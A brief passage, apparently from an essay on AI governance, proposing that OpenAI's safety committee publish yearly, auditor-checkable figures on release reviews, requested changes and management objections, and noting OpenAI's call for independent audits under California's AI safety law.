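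Five years would be too long at OpenAI, where a model can be out of date within months. The safety committee could instead publish yearly figures on how many releases it reviewed, how often it asked for changes, how often management objected, and who prevailed. The figures would not reveal anyone's private remarks, and an outside auditor could check them against the minutes and drafts without publishing either. OpenAI has called for independent audits in a letter to California's governor about the state's AI safety law.
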